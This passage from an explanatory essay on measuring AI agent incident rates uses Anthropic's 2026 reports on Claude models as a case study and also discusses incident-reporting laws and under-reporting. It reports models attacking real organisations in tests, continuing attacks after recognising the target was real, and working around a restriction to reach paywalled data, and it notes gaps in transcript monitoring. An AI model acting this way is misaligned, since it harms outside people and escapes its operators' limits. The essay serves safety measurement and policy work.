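In five reports from July to October 2026, Anthropic described harmful or unintended actions by its Claude models. All but a few of the cases came from tests rather than customer use. These reports are useful for trying out the template because Anthropic disclosed far more than the number of cases.

The July report does well on several entries. Anthropic named two of the three models and called the third an internal research model. It stated that the models ran without the safeguards in its released products, and that they were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, although a misconfiguration had left access open. It reported searching 141,006 test runs, and it counted the three incidents separately from the six runs involved, four of which attacked the same organisation.

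Anthropic did not calculate an incident rate, but three incidents in 141,006 runs is roughly 2.1 per 100,000, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.2. The July report does not break down the runs by model or kind of test, so readers can't adjust the rate for case mix.

The denominator matters even more. If we included the fourth incident and divided by the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wider search, the rate would be more than 2,500 times lower. That rate would be a poor measure of safety, because only 2% of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, and this kind of incident could hardly have happened without it.

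Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) provides a third denominator, from tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, with an interval from 10% to 36%. That is almost 5,000 times the share of runs in the July report. Both figures come from tests that told a model to attack a simulated network, with safeguards off, so neither measures how often Claude causes harm in ordinary work. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely there, but testing that belief would require exposure and incident counts from ordinary work.

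The August report discloses a weakness in detection. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only afterwards. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorted further cases into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. These categories help other companies decide what to search for, but calculating a rate for any of them would require the number of tasks in which Claude had the opportunity to take that kind of action.

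The July report contains two comparisons with people, neither of them measured. Anthropic wrote that Claude did what such exercises train human experts to do, which makes its behaviour sound normal. It also wrote that a human participant who went to the same lengths to upload a malicious software package would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise, which makes Claude's behaviour sound worse than a person's. Both remarks are plausible, but nobody had put people through the same misconfigured test.

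The reports do compare one model with another, and the September report corrected the July one twice on this. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but warned that this was not a controlled comparison. Anthropic later reran that model from several points in the same transcript. The model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so the earlier good result may have been luck.

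The other correction concerned the wording of the July report's claim that Claude had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed. Other evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting what an agent did and wrote, and labelling any account of its reasons as an interpretation.

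Anthropic's best comparison used a simulated copy of the incident. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. Every model faced the same scenario, so users' choice of tasks can't explain the gap. Human security testers could in principle attempt the same scenario to provide the missing baseline.

### What the law requires

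The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require some AI developers to report serious incidents. As enacted, none requires developers to report exposure, so the reports alone will not be enough to calculate incident rates.

The EU Act's duty applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which called for the chain of events behind an incident and an analysis of its root cause. A separate part of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data after sale. Some providers might record exposure as a result, but this part of the Act does not require an incident rate.

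Under SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, a developer must report the date of a critical safety incident, why it qualifies as one, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The RAISE Act's reporting duties begin in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline. Neither law requires developers to report how many tasks the model completed.

These laws would be little help to the invented company even if they did. A ten-minute payment failure is far below their thresholds, and they mostly bind the companies that develop models, while the companies that use the models hold the records of who got which task. A legislator who wanted rates would also have to define the unit, because a developer could count every command as a task if the law left "task" undefined.

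### Confidentiality and the incentive to under-report

Companies have reason not to publish everything in the template, since exposure figures reveal how much customers use a product. But a company can publish its case mix in percentages and its result as a standardised ratio, neither of which reveals the number of tasks. Readers could estimate the number of incidents from the width of the ratio's uncertainty interval, but this discloses little. An auditor could check the full figures confidentially.

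Publishing details of an incident can also harm its victims. In its October report, Anthropic left organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The template requires only the kind of task, the severity and the number of incidents, which a company can usually give without identifying anybody.

Privacy limits how long companies keep logs. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. If an incident took as long to surface as the false police tip did, a 30-day log would be deleted before anyone knew to check it. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could do more damage, such as when an agent can make purchases, which seems a reasonable compromise.

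The incentive to under-report is harder to deal with. A company that searches thoroughly finds more incidents and looks worse than a competitor that doesn't search. The developer also controls the records, and Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they learn. The threat of punishment from customers and regulators may not prevent concealment, because an incident that nobody outside the company noticed may never come to light.

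Publishing exposure, meaning how much work the agents did, helps somewhat, because a company with many incidents can then show that its rate is low if its agents did a lot of work. Outside access helps more. For example, Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with METR.

An outside reviewer can estimate how many incidents a company has missed. Suppose a reviewer searches the invented agent's changes without seeing the company's list and finds 60 incidents, 46 of which are among the 92 on record. The reviewer has found half of the recorded incidents, so the 60 are probably about half of all incidents, which puts the total near 120. The company would then have recorded 77% of them. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. It assumes that the two searches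 are independent, but obvious faults are easy for both searchers to find, so the true total is probably higher. The reviewer should search the engineers' changes in the same way, because finding missing incidents only for the agent would bias the comparison against it.
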